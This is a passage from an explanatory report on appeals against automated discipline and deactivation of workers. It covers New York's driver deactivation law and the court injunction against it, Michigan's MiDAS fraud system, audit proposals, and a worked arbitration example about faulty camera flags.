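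- the company has good grounds to believe that the driver would put riders or the public at unreasonable risk.

An account block also would not count as a deactivation until it had lasted 72 hours in a row, or 168 hours in total within a year. The table shows how the proposed rules would apply to four accusations.

| Accusation | What the company could do at once | What the driver would be owed |
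|---|---|---|
| A passenger reports an assault | Close the account | Detailed reasons within five days, and proof if the driver appeals |
| The driver lent the account to a friend | Close the account | Detailed reasons within five days, and proof if the driver appeals |
| A passenger says the driver kept nodding off | Block the account for just under 72 hours to investigate, or close it if the risk is unreasonable | Reasons and proof only if the company goes on to close it |
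| A safety score falls because of hard braking | Issue a warning or require training | Progressive discipline, then 14 days' notice, unless the risk is unreasonable |

These exceptions address the companies' most alarming example, because a company could remove a driver accused of assault the same day. According to the official summary in intro.nyc's *NYC Council Introduction 276* (2024), a company could remove a driver immediately if the driver "is alleged" to have committed such misconduct, so it would not need proof first. Under the state bill, if the company failed to substantiate the allegation, back pay would start only 15 days after the deactivation. A company could therefore remove an innocent driver, investigate for two weeks and restore the account without owing anything for the lost time.

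The exceptions are weaker for conduct of moderate severity. Apart from illegal discrimination, misconduct counts as egregious only if it puts other people in "imminent danger", and Reason reports that the Council rejected the broader phrase "conduct that endangers others". An exception for unreasonable risk appears in the proposed rules, which were still open for comment when the case reached a ruling, but not in the official summary. A company with a driver who speeds on most trips would have had to guess whether an arbitrator would call the danger imminent. It could owe months of back pay if it cut off the driver and the arbitrator disagreed, but someone could get hurt if it waited.

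A company could also find it harder to prove its case than an employer would in a union grievance. Under the state bill, the courts' rules of evidence apply to the company's case where applicable, whereas a grievance arbitrator can admit hearsay. If a passenger were too frightened to testify, a company might struggle to use the complaint before the city's trial office or a court.

The notice also cannot easily keep the passenger anonymous. It has to give the trip's date and start and end times, which would usually tell the driver who complained even with the name removed. The proposed rules let a company black out identifying details if it reasonably fears harm to the passenger, and a court, an arbitrator or the city could review that decision. But a driver cannot answer an accusation without knowing which trip it concerns. For a serious accusation, the driver's representative could see the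 full details if they agreed to keep them secret.

Seattle's wording would have avoided much of the dispute. Its definition covers endangering someone's safety, threats, harassment and abuse, without the word "imminent". The law also allows immediate removal but sets a deadline for the investigation. A company under that wording has little basis for claiming it must keep a dangerous worker.

### The injunction and the Contracts Clause

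On 21 July 2026, a week before the law was due to take effect, Judge Gregory Woods of the federal district court in Manhattan issued a preliminary injunction that stopped the city from enforcing it while the lawsuits continue. He relied on the Contracts Clause of the US Constitution, which limits how far states and cities can interfere with existing contracts. Courts ask whether a law substantially impairs the contract and, if so, whether it serves a significant public purpose by reasonable means.

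*Judge Grants Injunction To Uber, Lyft* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that Woods thought the companies would likely show that the law substantially impaired their contracts with drivers. Wiessner quotes him as writing that the law protects "a narrow class of drivers" and does not advance a broader social or economic interest. According to Reason, Uber deactivated only about 1% of its drivers, and if Lyft's rate was similar, the two companies deactivated just under 900 people in total. Some of them had presumably done something serious, so the companies would have wronged even fewer.

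That count is a poor measure of whom the law protects. Few unionised workers lose their jobs in any year either, but just cause also benefits those who stay, because their employer has to treat them carefully. More than 80,000 drivers would have had the same security. The figure of 900 may also be low, since 12,000 possible reinstatements over seven years is about 1,700 a year, though the two figures may not measure the same thing.

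The 92% figure is also inconclusive because it is based on the companies' own labels and so includes false fraud flags. Uber had applied the fraud label to the drivers who won in Amsterdam.

Woods has a stronger point about the contracts. Drivers and companies had agreed to terms that let the companies end the relationship, and the city changed those terms midway, reaching back seven years. A union that wins just cause through bargaining never faces this objection, because the employer has signed the contract. The Contracts Clause protects only agreements that already exist when a law passes, so a law that applied only to new agreements and dropped the look-back should be much easier to defend.

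The city appealed to the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York. By late September, unions and workers' rights groups had asked the court to lift the block on the law, according to Law360's *Unions Urge 2nd Circ. To Back Reviving Uber, Lyft Driver Law*. Drivers cannot use the law unless the court lifts the block.

### The separate law for couriers

The Council passed a similar measure for food delivery workers on the same day in December 2025. The vote was 40 to 8, according to Briefly, an aggregator that carried an amNewYork article as *'Unfair deactivation' ban bill designed to protect NYC rideshare drivers*. Adams did not veto the measure. intro.nyc's *NYC Council Introduction 1332* (2025) summarises it as a ban on deactivating couriers without just cause or a genuine economic reason. In November 2026, Lebowitz (2026) reported in *Mamdani Administration Battling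 Yet Another Suit By Delivery Apps Fighting Worker Protections* that Uber, Instacart and Amazon were suing the city over it.

The safety argument is weaker for couriers, who meet customers at the door for a few seconds, than for drivers, who may be alone with a passenger for half an hour. The Ninth Circuit drew a related distinction when it explained that Seattle might trust customer ratings less for deliveries because a passenger can judge whether the driving was safe, but someone receiving a meal did not see the trip.

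The companies can still use Judge Woods's reasoning to argue that few couriers lose their accounts. They will have a harder time arguing that the city singled out two firms, because the plaintiffs include a grocery service and a large retailer.

### Where workers already appeal

A New York City law in effect since July 2021 covers workers at fast food chains with at least 30 restaurants nationwide. After a 30-day probation period, an employer may not dismiss workers, or cut their hours by more than 15%, without just cause or an economic reason. Workers can complain to the city, sue, or go to arbitration that the city arranges.

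Restaurant trade groups argued that federal labour law leaves just-cause protections to collective bargaining. The Second Circuit disagreed in 2024 and treated the city's law as a minimum standard that a city may set. So a legislature can give at-will employees just-cause protection without a union, at least where no existing contract prevents it.

Starbucks fired Austin Locke, a barista in Queens, shortly after his store voted to unionise in 2022. The city sued on his behalf, and Starbucks agreed to take him back and pay him about $21,000. Without the city's help, a worker like him would have had to find a lawyer for a claim worth a few months of fast-food wages.

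Seattle's law has had modest results so far. The Seattle Office of Labor Standards' *App-Based Worker Deactivation Rights Ordinance Stands Against a Challenge* reports that 249 workers asked about the law between January 2025 and the March 2026 ruling. The office helped more than 30 of them get their accounts back and made companies redo the deactivation process correctly in more than 20 instances. These figures don't give a success rate, because some of the 249 may not have lost an account. The office could not yet enforce the ban on unwarranted deactivations.

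Washington State's system for ride-hailing drivers comes closest to grievance arbitration. A 2022 state law replaced an earlier Seattle scheme and funds a driver resource centre through a 15-cent fee on each trip. The Teamsters-affiliated Drivers Union runs the centre, which can represent any driver who appeals. The company must hand over the information behind its decision and try to settle. If that fails, a panel that includes a neutral member whom both sides agree on applies a just-cause standard and can order back pay.

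This gives drivers most of what a union supplies in arbitration. An experienced representative handles their cases, funding for this help does not depend on their own earnings, and both sides have a say in who decides. University of Washington researchers found that around 80% of drivers who had a representative when they appealed under the earlier Seattle scheme got their accounts back.

The four-in-five figure may overstate the share of deactivations that were mistaken, because drivers who were plainly at fault may not have asked for help and the centre could concentrate on its better cases. A company may also restore an account because fighting the appeal costs more. Even so, many of the companies' decisions were reversed after a conversation with somebody who knew the rules, and most of those drivers would otherwise have had only the app's own appeal form.

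In Canada, Uber voluntarily agreed in 2022 to let UFCW Canada, a private-sector union, represent drivers and couriers who lose their accounts. Workers can ask for a union representative without joining the union or paying dues, and Uber and the union share the cost. But the deal is not a collective agreement, so workers get a skilled advocate without the just-cause standard that a unionised worker's advocate could rely on.

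Some of Uber's Canadian drivers may soon have just cause protection and access to an arbitrator. In 2025 a UFCW local won certification for drivers in Victoria, British Columbia, where the law requires every collective agreement to include just cause and a way to settle disputes without a strike. The drivers will have these protections once they have a first contract.

### State bills on automated discipline

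State legislators have mostly tried to regulate the software. California's SB 7, which supporters called the No Robo Bosses Act, would have barred employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline, dismiss or deactivate a worker. If an employer relied mainly on the system, a person would have had to review other relevant information. Employers would also have had to tell workers about the system. Legislators removed a right of appeal from an earlier draft before passing the bill.

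Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 7 in October 2025. He shared the concern about unregulated software but thought the bill was too broad, because its notice requirements would have applied even to businesses that used innocuous tools. Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, introduced a successor, SB 947, in 2026.

Even if Newsom had signed SB 7, most California workers would have remained at-will, so a manager who looked at the footage and saw that the camera had made an error could still have lawfully fired the driver. Requiring a person to review dismissals is useful only if that person needs a good reason to approve them.

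California privacy regulations that businesses must follow from January 2027 cover software that replaces a person's judgement in decisions such as dismissals. A business subject to the rules must generally let the worker opt out or appeal to someone with the power to overturn the decision. Like Article 22 of the GDPR, the regulations do not define a wrong decision.

An older California law is narrower but stronger. Since 2022, large warehouse employers have had to give workers a written description of any quota, and may not penalise them for missing a quota they were never told about or one that leaves no time for breaks. In 2024 the state fined Amazon $5.9 million over quotas at two warehouses. The law sets a standard, but only for notice and a small part of what makes a rule reasonable.

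The New York State Assembly bill would go furthest because it would apply Local Law 52's whole scheme statewide. BillTrack50's *NY A10101* (2026) lists the bill as in committee and notes that the attorney general would enforce it outside New York City. A state law would protect more drivers, which would partly answer Judge Woods's objection about the narrow class of workers protected. The Contracts Clause would still be an obstacle unless the law applied only to agreements made after it passed.

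## Errors that a single appeal does not reveal

An arbitrator normally decides whether one worker deserved a penalty. That is often sufficient when a supervisor made the mistake, because the mistake probably affected nobody else. Software applies the same logic to everyone, so a fault that got one driver dismissed may have got hundreds of others dismissed too, and most of them will never appeal.

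### Mistakes, biased rules and broken systems

An individual mistake concerns one worker's facts, for example when a manager enters a colleague's absence on that worker's record. A single hearing is good at finding such errors because the worker knows what happened and can bring proof.

A biased rule works as its designers intended but is harder on one group, as with the walking-speed standard that older workers miss more often. In a single hearing, the log is accurate and the worker did miss the standard. The bias appears only in figures for the whole workforce, including the people who met the standard. A union can ask for those figures but is unlikely to do so over one written warning.

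A broken system repeats the same error, but in a single hearing that error looks like an individual mistake. Suppose attendance software mishandles the change to summer time and records a night-shift worker as an hour late. The worker proves the error with a gate record, and the arbitrator cancels the penalty points. Everyone else on that shift still has their points, and nobody at the hearing was required to ask about the other workers.

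### What appeals leave uncorrected

Suppose software wrongly flags 10,000 workers, 5% of them appeal, and 60% of those win.

- Appeals: 5% of 10,000 = 500
- Successful appeals: 60% of 500 = 300
- Errors left: 10,000 − 300 = 9,700

Better hearings would barely help, because 9,500 errors would remain even if arbitrators decided every case correctly. The workers affected by those errors never appealed. Some probably thought a warning was not worth contesting, and others probably found new jobs or assumed that the software was right.

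The share of appeals that succeed is also a poor measure of how often the system is wrong. The table compares two invented systems with identical appeal records.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Workers flagged | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Wrongly flagged | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrongly flagged workers who appeal | 500 | 500 |
| Wrongly flagged workers who win | 300 | 300 |
| Rightly flagged workers who appeal and lose | 100 | 100 |
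| Share of appeals that succeed | 50% | 50% |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 50% | 5% |
| Errors left uncorrected | 9,700 | 700 |

Half of the wrongly flagged workers appeal under System B, perhaps because the penalty is dismissal and a union helps them, compared with only one in twenty under System A. Yet either company could truthfully announce that appeals had overturned just 1.5% of its flags. Finding the real error rate requires checking a random sample of all flags, including uncontested ones.

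### How MiDAS decided

In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which looked for fraud in unemployment benefit claims up to six years old. It used fixed rules that agency staff had written, not machine learning.

Many cases began with a comparison between a person's benefits and the wages employers reported for each quarter. The dissenting judge in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (a 2023 federal appeals ruling, on FindLaw) gave the example of a woman who receives benefits in January and earns $1,300 at a new job in March. MiDAS would spread the $1,300 over the quarter's 13 weeks, so she would seem to have earned $100 a week while claiming benefits.

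The system then sent a questionnaire that did not contain the word "fraud". It asked whether the person had intentionally given false information and why they believed they were entitled to benefits. One possible answer to the second question, "I needed the money", led to an automatic finding of fraud even if the person had answered "no" to the first. Failing to reply within ten days (14 for people who received paper mail) also led to an automatic finding of fraud, according to *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, 2020).

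A person found guilty had to repay the benefits plus a penalty of up to four times as much, with interest. Anyone who did not appeal within 30 days received a demand for payment, and the state could then seize their tax refunds and part of their wages.

### What the review found

The agency switched off automatic fraud decisions in August 2015 and later rechecked the cases. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) reports that the fraud allegations concerned 49,910 people, some with more than one case. The results for cases that nobody had appealed were:

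| Who made the original finding | Cases reviewed | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| The computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| The computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

Together, these come to about 44,100 reversals, or 70% of the unappealed cases. The agency said that in most of them, people had received money they were not entitled to but had not meant to commit fraud. The system had therefore often identified a real overpayment but wrongly treated it as fraud. A just-cause case can depend on the same distinction, as when a worker has missed a target but has not been idle.

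Press reports often give a higher error rate of 93%, which comes from an earlier review of about 22,000 cases decided by computer. The dissenting judge noted that people had since questioned that figure. The 2017 results cover more cases and are a better guide.

The reversal rate was about half as high where an investigator took part, but the agency may have sent investigators different kinds of cases, so human review may not be the reason. The district court also found that staff who made fraud decisions used the same rules as the computer, including the rule that silence meant fraud. Even with an investigator involved, more than two in five findings were reversed when properly checked.

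### Why individual appeals did not stop it

Appeals resolved 4,955 cases, about 7% of the total. The later review reversed almost nine times as many findings, all in cases that no one had appealed.

Many people did not appeal because they did not know they had been accused. Letters went to old addresses, and thousands came back undelivered. Staff did not answer over 90% of calls to the number on the notices. The notices also did not mention that someone with a good reason could appeal late. Rachael Kohl, a law professor who has represented claimants, writes in *Automated Stategraft* that the agency continued to treat unappealed findings as final even when the notice had never arrived.

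People who appealed usually did well. FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016) reports that judges upheld only 8% of the fraud findings they reviewed, compared with 21% of the agency's other contested decisions. These results alone could not show how often the system was wrong, since wrongly accused people might have been much more likely to appeal. But a 92% failure rate was a very good reason to check the cases that nobody had contested.

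The judges had no power to order such a check. Each judge could overturn only the finding in the case being appealed, while MiDAS issued more findings every night. The backlog of appeals passed 26,000 in April 2015. According to the dissenting judge in *Cahoo*, when some judges objected to the agency privately sending them its reasons for suspecting fraud, the agency removed them from fraud appeals.

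Appealing on time did not always protect people either. In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court describes how Grant Bauserman received a bill for $19,910 in December 2014 and promptly protested. The agency seized his tax refund the following June, then declared its findings void in September and returned the money.

In *Code and Consequences*, the law professor Gilman (2026) attributes the end of automatic decisions to pressure from the federal government, a federal class action, press attention and public outcry. Gilman argues that individual hearings are vital but cannot deal with harm on this scale.

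### How the litigation ended

The federal class action ended first. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017) reports a settlement under which trained staff would review all potential fraud cases and the agency would not collect money while an appeal was pending. By then the agency was already reviewing the old cases, and it later refunded more than $20.8 million.

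Bauserman's own class action took much longer. In July 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled four to three that people could claim damages from the state for violating their constitutional right to due process. The state settled for $20 million, and the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024) reports that a judge gave final approval in January 2024, more than eight years after the system stopped. Carr's *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (2024) reports that about 3,000 people shared the money. The agency had wrongly accused about 40,000, but Michigan Public's *Judge OKs list of people eligible for $20 million unemployment fraud settlement* (2023) reports that only those who had lost money without a chance to be heard could claim.

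The *Cahoo* plaintiffs did worse. The district court refused to let them sue as a class because the outcome would depend on whether each person had received notice. The appeals court then held that two senior officials were immune, partly because the four remaining plaintiffs could have appealed before the state took anything from them. An appeal process that most people never used therefore helped protect the officials responsible. Two contractors settled, one for $120,000 and the other for $60,000.

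A fourth lawsuit, from 2022, accused the agency of making people repay pandemic-era benefits before their appeals had finished, which it had promised in 2017 not to do. The case ended in a $55 million settlement. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michiganders benefit from UIA reforms inspired by pandemic-era lawsuit* (2025) reports that the settlement received final approval in May 2025.

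### Arbitration's tools for wider faults

In a group grievance, a union brings several workers' shared complaint to an arbitrator in one hearing. If a software update led to 300 warnings for hard braking, the union could challenge all of them together. This works when the cases depend on the same question, such as whether the company announced the change, but it works badly when each driver has a different excuse.

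In a policy grievance, the union challenges a rule or practice and does not need a penalised worker. The unions did this in Irving, over random alcohol tests, and in Coach Canada, over driver-facing cameras. A policy grievance is the best way to challenge a biased rule, because results for the whole workforce are clearly relevant to it.

Arbitrators do not have to follow earlier awards, but they usually follow one that interpreted the same clause for the same employer and union. Bora Laskin, an arbitrator who later became a judge, wrote in a 1954 award that a later arbitrator should depart from such a ruling only with a "clear conviction" that it was wrong.

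An award helps later workers most when it states a general requirement. If an arbitrator rules that the employer may not discipline anyone on an automated flag without interviewing them, the union can rely on that ruling in every later case. A finding that the camera misread one clip settles only that clip, and the next driver still has to dispute their own.

An employer can also prevent a useful award by settling the strongest grievances on terms that set no precedent, and then keep using the software. Expedited hearings, which would make large numbers of appeals affordable, usually set no precedent either, so a union should keep some cases for a full hearing.

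Stewards may notice a pattern before any arbitrator does. Three members with the same odd lateness record in one week are enough to raise suspicion, if they all go to the same steward. A union can improve its chances of spotting a pattern by negotiating for a copy of every automated penalty and keeping them in one shared log.

Finally, an arbitrator can order the employer to stop a practice. Francine Lamy gave Coach Canada 90 days to end the practices she had ruled against. An order about a faulty system should also require the employer to find and cancel the penalties it has already imposed because of the fault. Grievance deadlines may limit this remedy. Arbitrators often treat a continuing practice as a new breach each time it occurs, but may limit back pay to the period just before the union filed its grievance.

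### Whether they would have stopped MiDAS

If the people MiDAS accused had belonged to a union with these tools, the union would have received copies of the penalty notices even when the letters did not reach its members. It could easily have challenged the questionnaire in a policy grievance without understanding the software, because anyone could see that silence was not proof of fraud and that "I needed the money" was not a confession.

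The income averaging would have been harder to find, but an information request and a few members' payslips would probably have exposed it. The agency would also have had to prove intent, and it usually had no evidence of it.

Speed would have been the main problem. At the FMCS average of about 14 months from grievance to award, a grievance filed in January 2014 would have produced a ruling around March 2015, only five months before the state switched MiDAS off after 22 months in use. Arbitration would have stopped MiDAS in time only if the arbitrator had suspended the penalties while the case was pending, and many arbitrators doubt they have this power unless the contract grants it.

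Arbitration would probably have worked much better after the ruling, because one order could have reopened every case. The state took until August 2017 to finish its review and until 2024 to pay damages.

MiDAS was also unusually easy to challenge, because its errors were large and its worst rules were printed on a form. A camera that misidentifies phones slightly more often when drivers have darker skin would produce scattered mistakes that look ordinary, and few stewards would see enough of them to notice the difference. An award also binds only one employer and one union, while the vendor may sell the same model to hundreds of companies. Kohl reports that MiDAS became a basis for software sold to other states.

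### Audits that appeals set off

Audits and regulators can fill some of these gaps. Two papers explain how individual complaints could start an audit. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (2025) proposes databases where people report bad experiences with a system, and a method for finding groups that the system harms more than others. In tests on vaccine reports and mortgage decisions, the method identified such groups from a fairly small number of reports. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) argues that individual reports reveal harms but become a basis for action only when somebody combines them.

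Counting appeals to find errors relies on assumptions about who reports them. If night-shift workers complain half as often as day-shift workers about the same fault, a simple count will make the system seem to treat them more fairly than it does. A union or regulator can use appeals to decide where to look, then check a random sample of decisions to measure the problem.

The French drivers' complaint led the Dutch regulator to find a system-wide fault at Uber, but the regulator fined the company eight years after the earliest incidents, so workers also need an audit that starts sooner. The EU's Platform Work Directive moves in this direction by requiring platforms to prevent similar decisions.

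A collective agreement could, for example, require the employer to check 400 random flags of one type if five workers successfully contest that type within three months, or if an arbitrator finds a fault in the software. At half an hour per flag and $40 an hour, the check would cost $8,000, less than the arbitrator's fee for one dismissal case in California. It would find about 200 errors under System A and about 20 under System B, a difference that chance could not plausibly explain.

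The count that triggers an audit should include settlements and flags that managers withdraw after a complaint, because the employer could otherwise avoid an audit by quietly giving in to everyone who appeals. The union should help to draw the sample and choose the reviewers. The reviewers should also contact the workers concerned, since they could repeat the software's mistakes if they only replay the footage.

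If the audit finds a serious fault, the employer should suspend penalties based on that type of flag and reopen old cases without waiting for workers to ask. An audit of the flags will not reveal every biased rule, because it leaves out workers the system did not flag. To find the remaining biased rules, the employer would have to compare flag rates between groups across the whole workforce. A regulator with access to several employers could check whether the same vendor's software produces the same gap elsewhere.

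## A workable appeal process applied to one dismissal

An audit can find a fault that affects hundreds of workers, but each of them still needs an answer about their own job. An employer and a union could combine the parts of just cause into one process, with most steps coming before any penalty takes effect.

| Step | Who acts | Time limit | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Announce the rule, the penalty and any software update that changes what counts as a breach | Employer, to workers and union | 30 days before enforcing it | Notice; the KVP conditions |
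| 2. Preserve the footage, software version and settings | Employer and vendor | From the flag until any appeal ends | Burden of proof; the union's right to records |
| 3. Send written reasons with the evidence | A named manager | Within 5 days of the flag | *Loudermill*; a precise charge |
| 4. Interview the worker, with a union representative | The same manager | Within 10 days of the flag | *Weingarten* and *Loudermill* |
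| 5. Investigate and decide | A manager who can cancel the flag and the penalty | Within 14 days of the flag | Daugherty's questions; *William Scott* |
| 6. Hold a hearing, if the union appeals | An arbitrator whom both sides chose | Appeal within 30 days, hearing 30 days later, ruling within 48 hours | The employer must prove its case |
| 7. Carry out the remedy | Employer and vendor | Within 7 days of the ruling | Reinstatement, back pay, a clean record |
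| 8. Look for other workers affected | Employer and union | Within 60 days of finding a software fault | Group and policy grievances |

The two sides could adjust these suggested time limits. Even if everyone used all the time allowed, a ruling would come 76 days after the flag, compared with the FMCS average of about 434 days from grievance to award.

Some contracts already contain parts of this process. The City of Everett's *Collective Bargaining Agreement 2025-2027* (2025), which covers bus drivers in Washington State, generally lets supervisors watch only the three minutes before and after an incident. That is also a sensible amount of footage to preserve. The city must give the worker a copy of the recording at least 24 hours before a disciplinary meeting, and must log who watched it, why, for how long and what they found. A similar log might have helped Uber in the Amsterdam court.

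One part of the Everett clause would work badly with automated flags. The city may discipline a driver for any misconduct it sees in those six minutes, even if it was looking for something else. Supervisors need a reason to look, such as a complaint or an accident. If a flag counted as a reason, every false flag would let the employer search six minutes of footage for other offences. A contract for automated systems should let the employer discipline a worker only for the conduct the software flagged, unless the footage shows serious danger.

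The vendor often stores the footage, so the employer's contract has to require the vendor to preserve it in the same way. The Canadian Union of Public Employees' guide *Bargaining strong collective agreements* recommends a clause guaranteeing that technology contracts with outside firms conform to the collective agreement.

The best template for the written reasons is the Seattle Office of Labor Standards' *Model Notice of Deactivation* (2024). The company fills in the part of its policy that the worker violated, the time and place of each incident, how long the deactivation will last and how the worker can remedy it. Someone at the company must then certify, under penalty of perjury, that the notice comes with true copies of the records the company relied on, which nobody can honestly do if one of those records is a clip that no longer exists.

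Other union clauses are meant to restrict the evidence itself. According to *UPS Installs On-Truck Surveillance Cameras*, by TDU, a reform group within the Teamsters union, the UPS contract forbids dismissing a driver based solely on technology but allows lesser discipline, so an unchecked flag could still lead to a warning. TDU's *Surveillance Cameras in Your Truck* suggests asking for a rule that an eyewitness must verify camera footage. Delivery drivers usually work alone, so this rule would exclude nearly all camera evidence, including clips that are plainly accurate.

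The hearing can be fast only if the arbitrator is available and the parties give up written briefs. *In the Matter of the Arbitration* (Espinosa, 2026) concerned the Washington Post's dismissal of the columnist Karen Attiah. The arbitrator heard the witnesses on one day, 4 June, but the record stayed open for briefs until 20 July. According to the Teamsters' (2026) summary for members, a tentative agreement at the school bus company First Student provides for regular arbitrators to hear deadlocked national grievances and requires national negotiations before any change to the camera system.

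### Four flags in 30 days

Suppose a unionised parcel company forbids drivers to hold a phone "while driving" and lets software dismiss anyone with more than three phone violations in 30 days. The company wrote this policy alone, and its collective agreement requires just cause. The software flags one driver four times. She has nine years' service and no earlier discipline.

| Day | Software version | Evidence at the hearing |
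|---|---|---|
| 4 | Old | None, because the system deletes clips after 14 days |
| 15 | New | Clip of a water bottle |
| 21 | New | Clip of a phone in her hand at a red light |
| 28 | New | Clip of a water bottle |

The old version ignored phones while the van was stationary. The update on day 12 removed that exception, and nobody told the drivers. After each flag, an alert appeared in the driver's app, and she closed it. On day 28 the system locked her out and emailed her a dismissal letter without anyone having watched the clips or spoken to her.

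If the company had followed the process, a manager would have watched the first bottle clip within days and cancelled the flag. The driver would probably have received a warning for the red light and kept working. Instead, the union has to file a grievance.

The driver had fair notice that she must not use a phone on the road, but it is less clear that she had notice that this included red lights. The company can argue that professional drivers know that waiting in traffic is still driving. US federal rules for commercial trucks define it that way, although many delivery vans are too light to fall under them. The union can reply that the company had let the same conduct pass until day 12. The settings log should help resolve this. If a manager chose to exclude stationary vans, the company tolerated the conduct and needed to announce the change. If the exclusion was a vendor default that nobody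 at the company knew about, the union's argument is weaker.

The company does much worse on proof. Two of the clips clearly show a bottle, not a phone. The company might argue that drinking at the wheel is distracting too, but it dismissed her for using a phone and can't change the charge afterwards.

The deleted clip is harder to assess. The two bottle errors came from the new version, so they are weak evidence of whether the old version was right on day 4. The deletion was routine and not an attempt to hide anything. But the company counted flags for 30 days and kept clips for only 14, so some dismissals were bound to rest on footage nobody could check. Unless someone who watched the clip can testify, the company has only the software's report, which probably does not prove the violation.

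The company has therefore proved at most one violation, or two if the arbitrator also accepts the deleted flag. The policy allows three, so the dismissal fails under the company's own rule even if the company wins every arguable point.

Without an investigation, the company loses its best fallback. Under Daugherty's approach, an employer can win if the manager reasonably believed the evidence, but here no manager had looked at it. The union could also challenge the claim that the software treats everyone equally. The software did not flag another driver who held a phone at a red light on day 10, but it flagged this driver for doing the same on day 21.

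An arbitrator would probably reinstate her with full back pay, less what she earned elsewhere, and allow a written warning for using her phone at the red light. FireRescue1's *Judge orders Mo. firefighter reinstated after fatal 2021 crash* (2026) reports that a judge upheld an award reinstating a Kansas City firefighter with back pay and a three-day suspension after a fire engine crash that killed three people. One award is a poor guide to another, but a longer suspension would be hard to justify for using a phone at a red light when nobody was hurt.

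The award should also require the company and its vendor to delete the three unproved flags from every score. The process allows at most 62 days between dismissal and ruling, so a driver who earns $1,000 a week would be owed at most about $8,900 in back pay. If the ruling took 434 days, back pay could reach $62,000, so the company also has a financial reason to agree to fast hearings.

The company then has to check whether the update also caused mistaken flags for other drivers. Suppose phone flags across its fleet rose from 6 a day to 15 after the update. If the drivers' behaviour did not change, 9 of every 15 new flags come from the update, either because it counts stationary vans or because it mistakes other objects for phones. Reviewing all 285 flags from day 12 to day 30 would cost $5,700, at half an hour each and $40 an hour. The company should cancel the mistaken flags and reopen any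 dismissals that depended on them.

### Where arbitrators could differ

Arbitrators could reasonably disagree about several parts of the case, but most of these disagreements affect only the warning and the back pay.

| Question | Better for the driver | Better for the company |
|---|---|---|
| Did she have notice about red lights? | No, so the warning goes too | Yes, so the warning stands |
| Does it matter that nobody interviewed her? | Yes, it cancels all discipline | No, because the clip is clear |
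| Can the deleted flag count? | No | Yes, if a reviewer who saw the clip testifies, so a short suspension is possible |
| Should she have contested the alerts? | No, because the app asked for no reply | Yes, so the arbitrator reduces her back pay |
| Can the company use the clips at all? | Not if the camera breached her privacy | Yes, if the safety purpose justified it |

The privacy question is more likely to matter in Canada. *Random drug testing at TTC violates Charter* (Wilson, 2026) covers a Toronto Transit Commission case in which the arbitrator held that an employer cannot rely on evidence it obtained in breach of an employee's reasonable expectation of privacy. If an arbitrator excluded this driver's clips, the company would lose its only proof of the red-light incident. She would then need another way to show the bottles, so her union might prefer to object only to the company's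 use of the footage.

The wording of the penalty rule could change the main result. This company's policy counts "violations", so a flag that shows a bottle does not count. If the union had agreed to a clause that made dismissal the penalty for four "system flags", an arbitrator who read it literally might uphold the dismissal because the driver did receive four flags. Other arbitrators would say that a false flag can't count, but a union should not rely on getting one of them.

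### The same facts under other rules

If she were an at-will employee, the dismissal would almost certainly be lawful anywhere in the United States except Montana, whatever the clips show. The bottle clips might still help her claim unemployment benefits, which states generally refuse to people dismissed for misconduct.

Now suppose she is self-employed and works through an app in an EU country that has put the Platform Work Directive into national law. The directive lets only a human close an account, so the automatic dismissal would be unlawful even if all four clips showed a phone. She could ask for a review, and she should get her account back because of the errors about the bottles.

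The deadline for correcting a wrong decision is two weeks after the platform makes it. But the worker can ask for a review later than that, and the platform then has two weeks to answer, so the deadline could pass before anyone has reviewed the case. National laws could fix this by also setting a deadline that runs from the review.

If all four clips had shown a phone, a person at the platform could look at them and close the account again without considering her nine years of service.

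A similar right may spread beyond Europe. Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026) describes a convention from the International Labour Organization, the UN's labour agency. The convention gives platform workers a written explanation and a review with "appropriate human involvement", but it will bind only countries that ratify it. Wolters Kluwer's *Same Algorithm, Different Rights* notes that the underlying risks also exist outside platforms. The same software could dismiss a van driver on an ordinary payroll, whom the convention does not cover. The University of Oxford's *Regulating AI at Work* (2026) lists a ban on automated termination among eight options for regulating workplaces in general.

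Under an ordinance like Seattle's, the company would have to warn the driver 14 days before closing her account and send her the records. She would have at least 90 days to challenge the decision, and the company would have 14 days to reply. It would have to prove the violations and choose a proportionate penalty, so it should lose. *Deactivation Resources*, from the Seattle workers' rights group Fair Work Center, explains that a worker can recover the account and lost pay if the app company cannot justify the deactivation.

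She might have to sue to get that result. The Seattle Office of Labor Standards' *What Deactivation Rights can the Office of Labor Standards enforce* lists the duties the city can enforce before 1 June 2027. They include notice, access to records and a timely reply, but not proof, consistency or proportionate penalties. Until then, the city could act on the missing clip but not on the water bottles.

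| Rules | The facts as they happened | If all four clips had shown a phone |
|---|---|---|
| Just cause in a union contract | Job back with pay, probably with a warning | Suspension or dismissal, depending on the arbitrator |
| At-will employment | Dismissal stands | Dismissal stands |
| EU platform review, self-employed worker | Account probably restored | A person can close the account again |
| Seattle-type ordinance | Account restored with lost pay, perhaps after a lawsuit | Depends on whether closing the account was proportionate |

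With four real violations, the result under just cause is uncertain because the driver received alerts but no real progressive discipline. One arbitrator might find that she had four chances to improve, while another might find that an alert she could tap away was not a warning and replace the dismissal with a long suspension.

### A flag for assault

Suppose the software flags the same driver once, for assaulting a customer. If the flag is right, waiting two weeks to act would put other customers at risk, so the company should suspend her at once and hold the interview, the investigation and any arbitration afterwards. The company would still need just cause to dismiss her, and many US arbitrators would require clear and convincing evidence of an assault.

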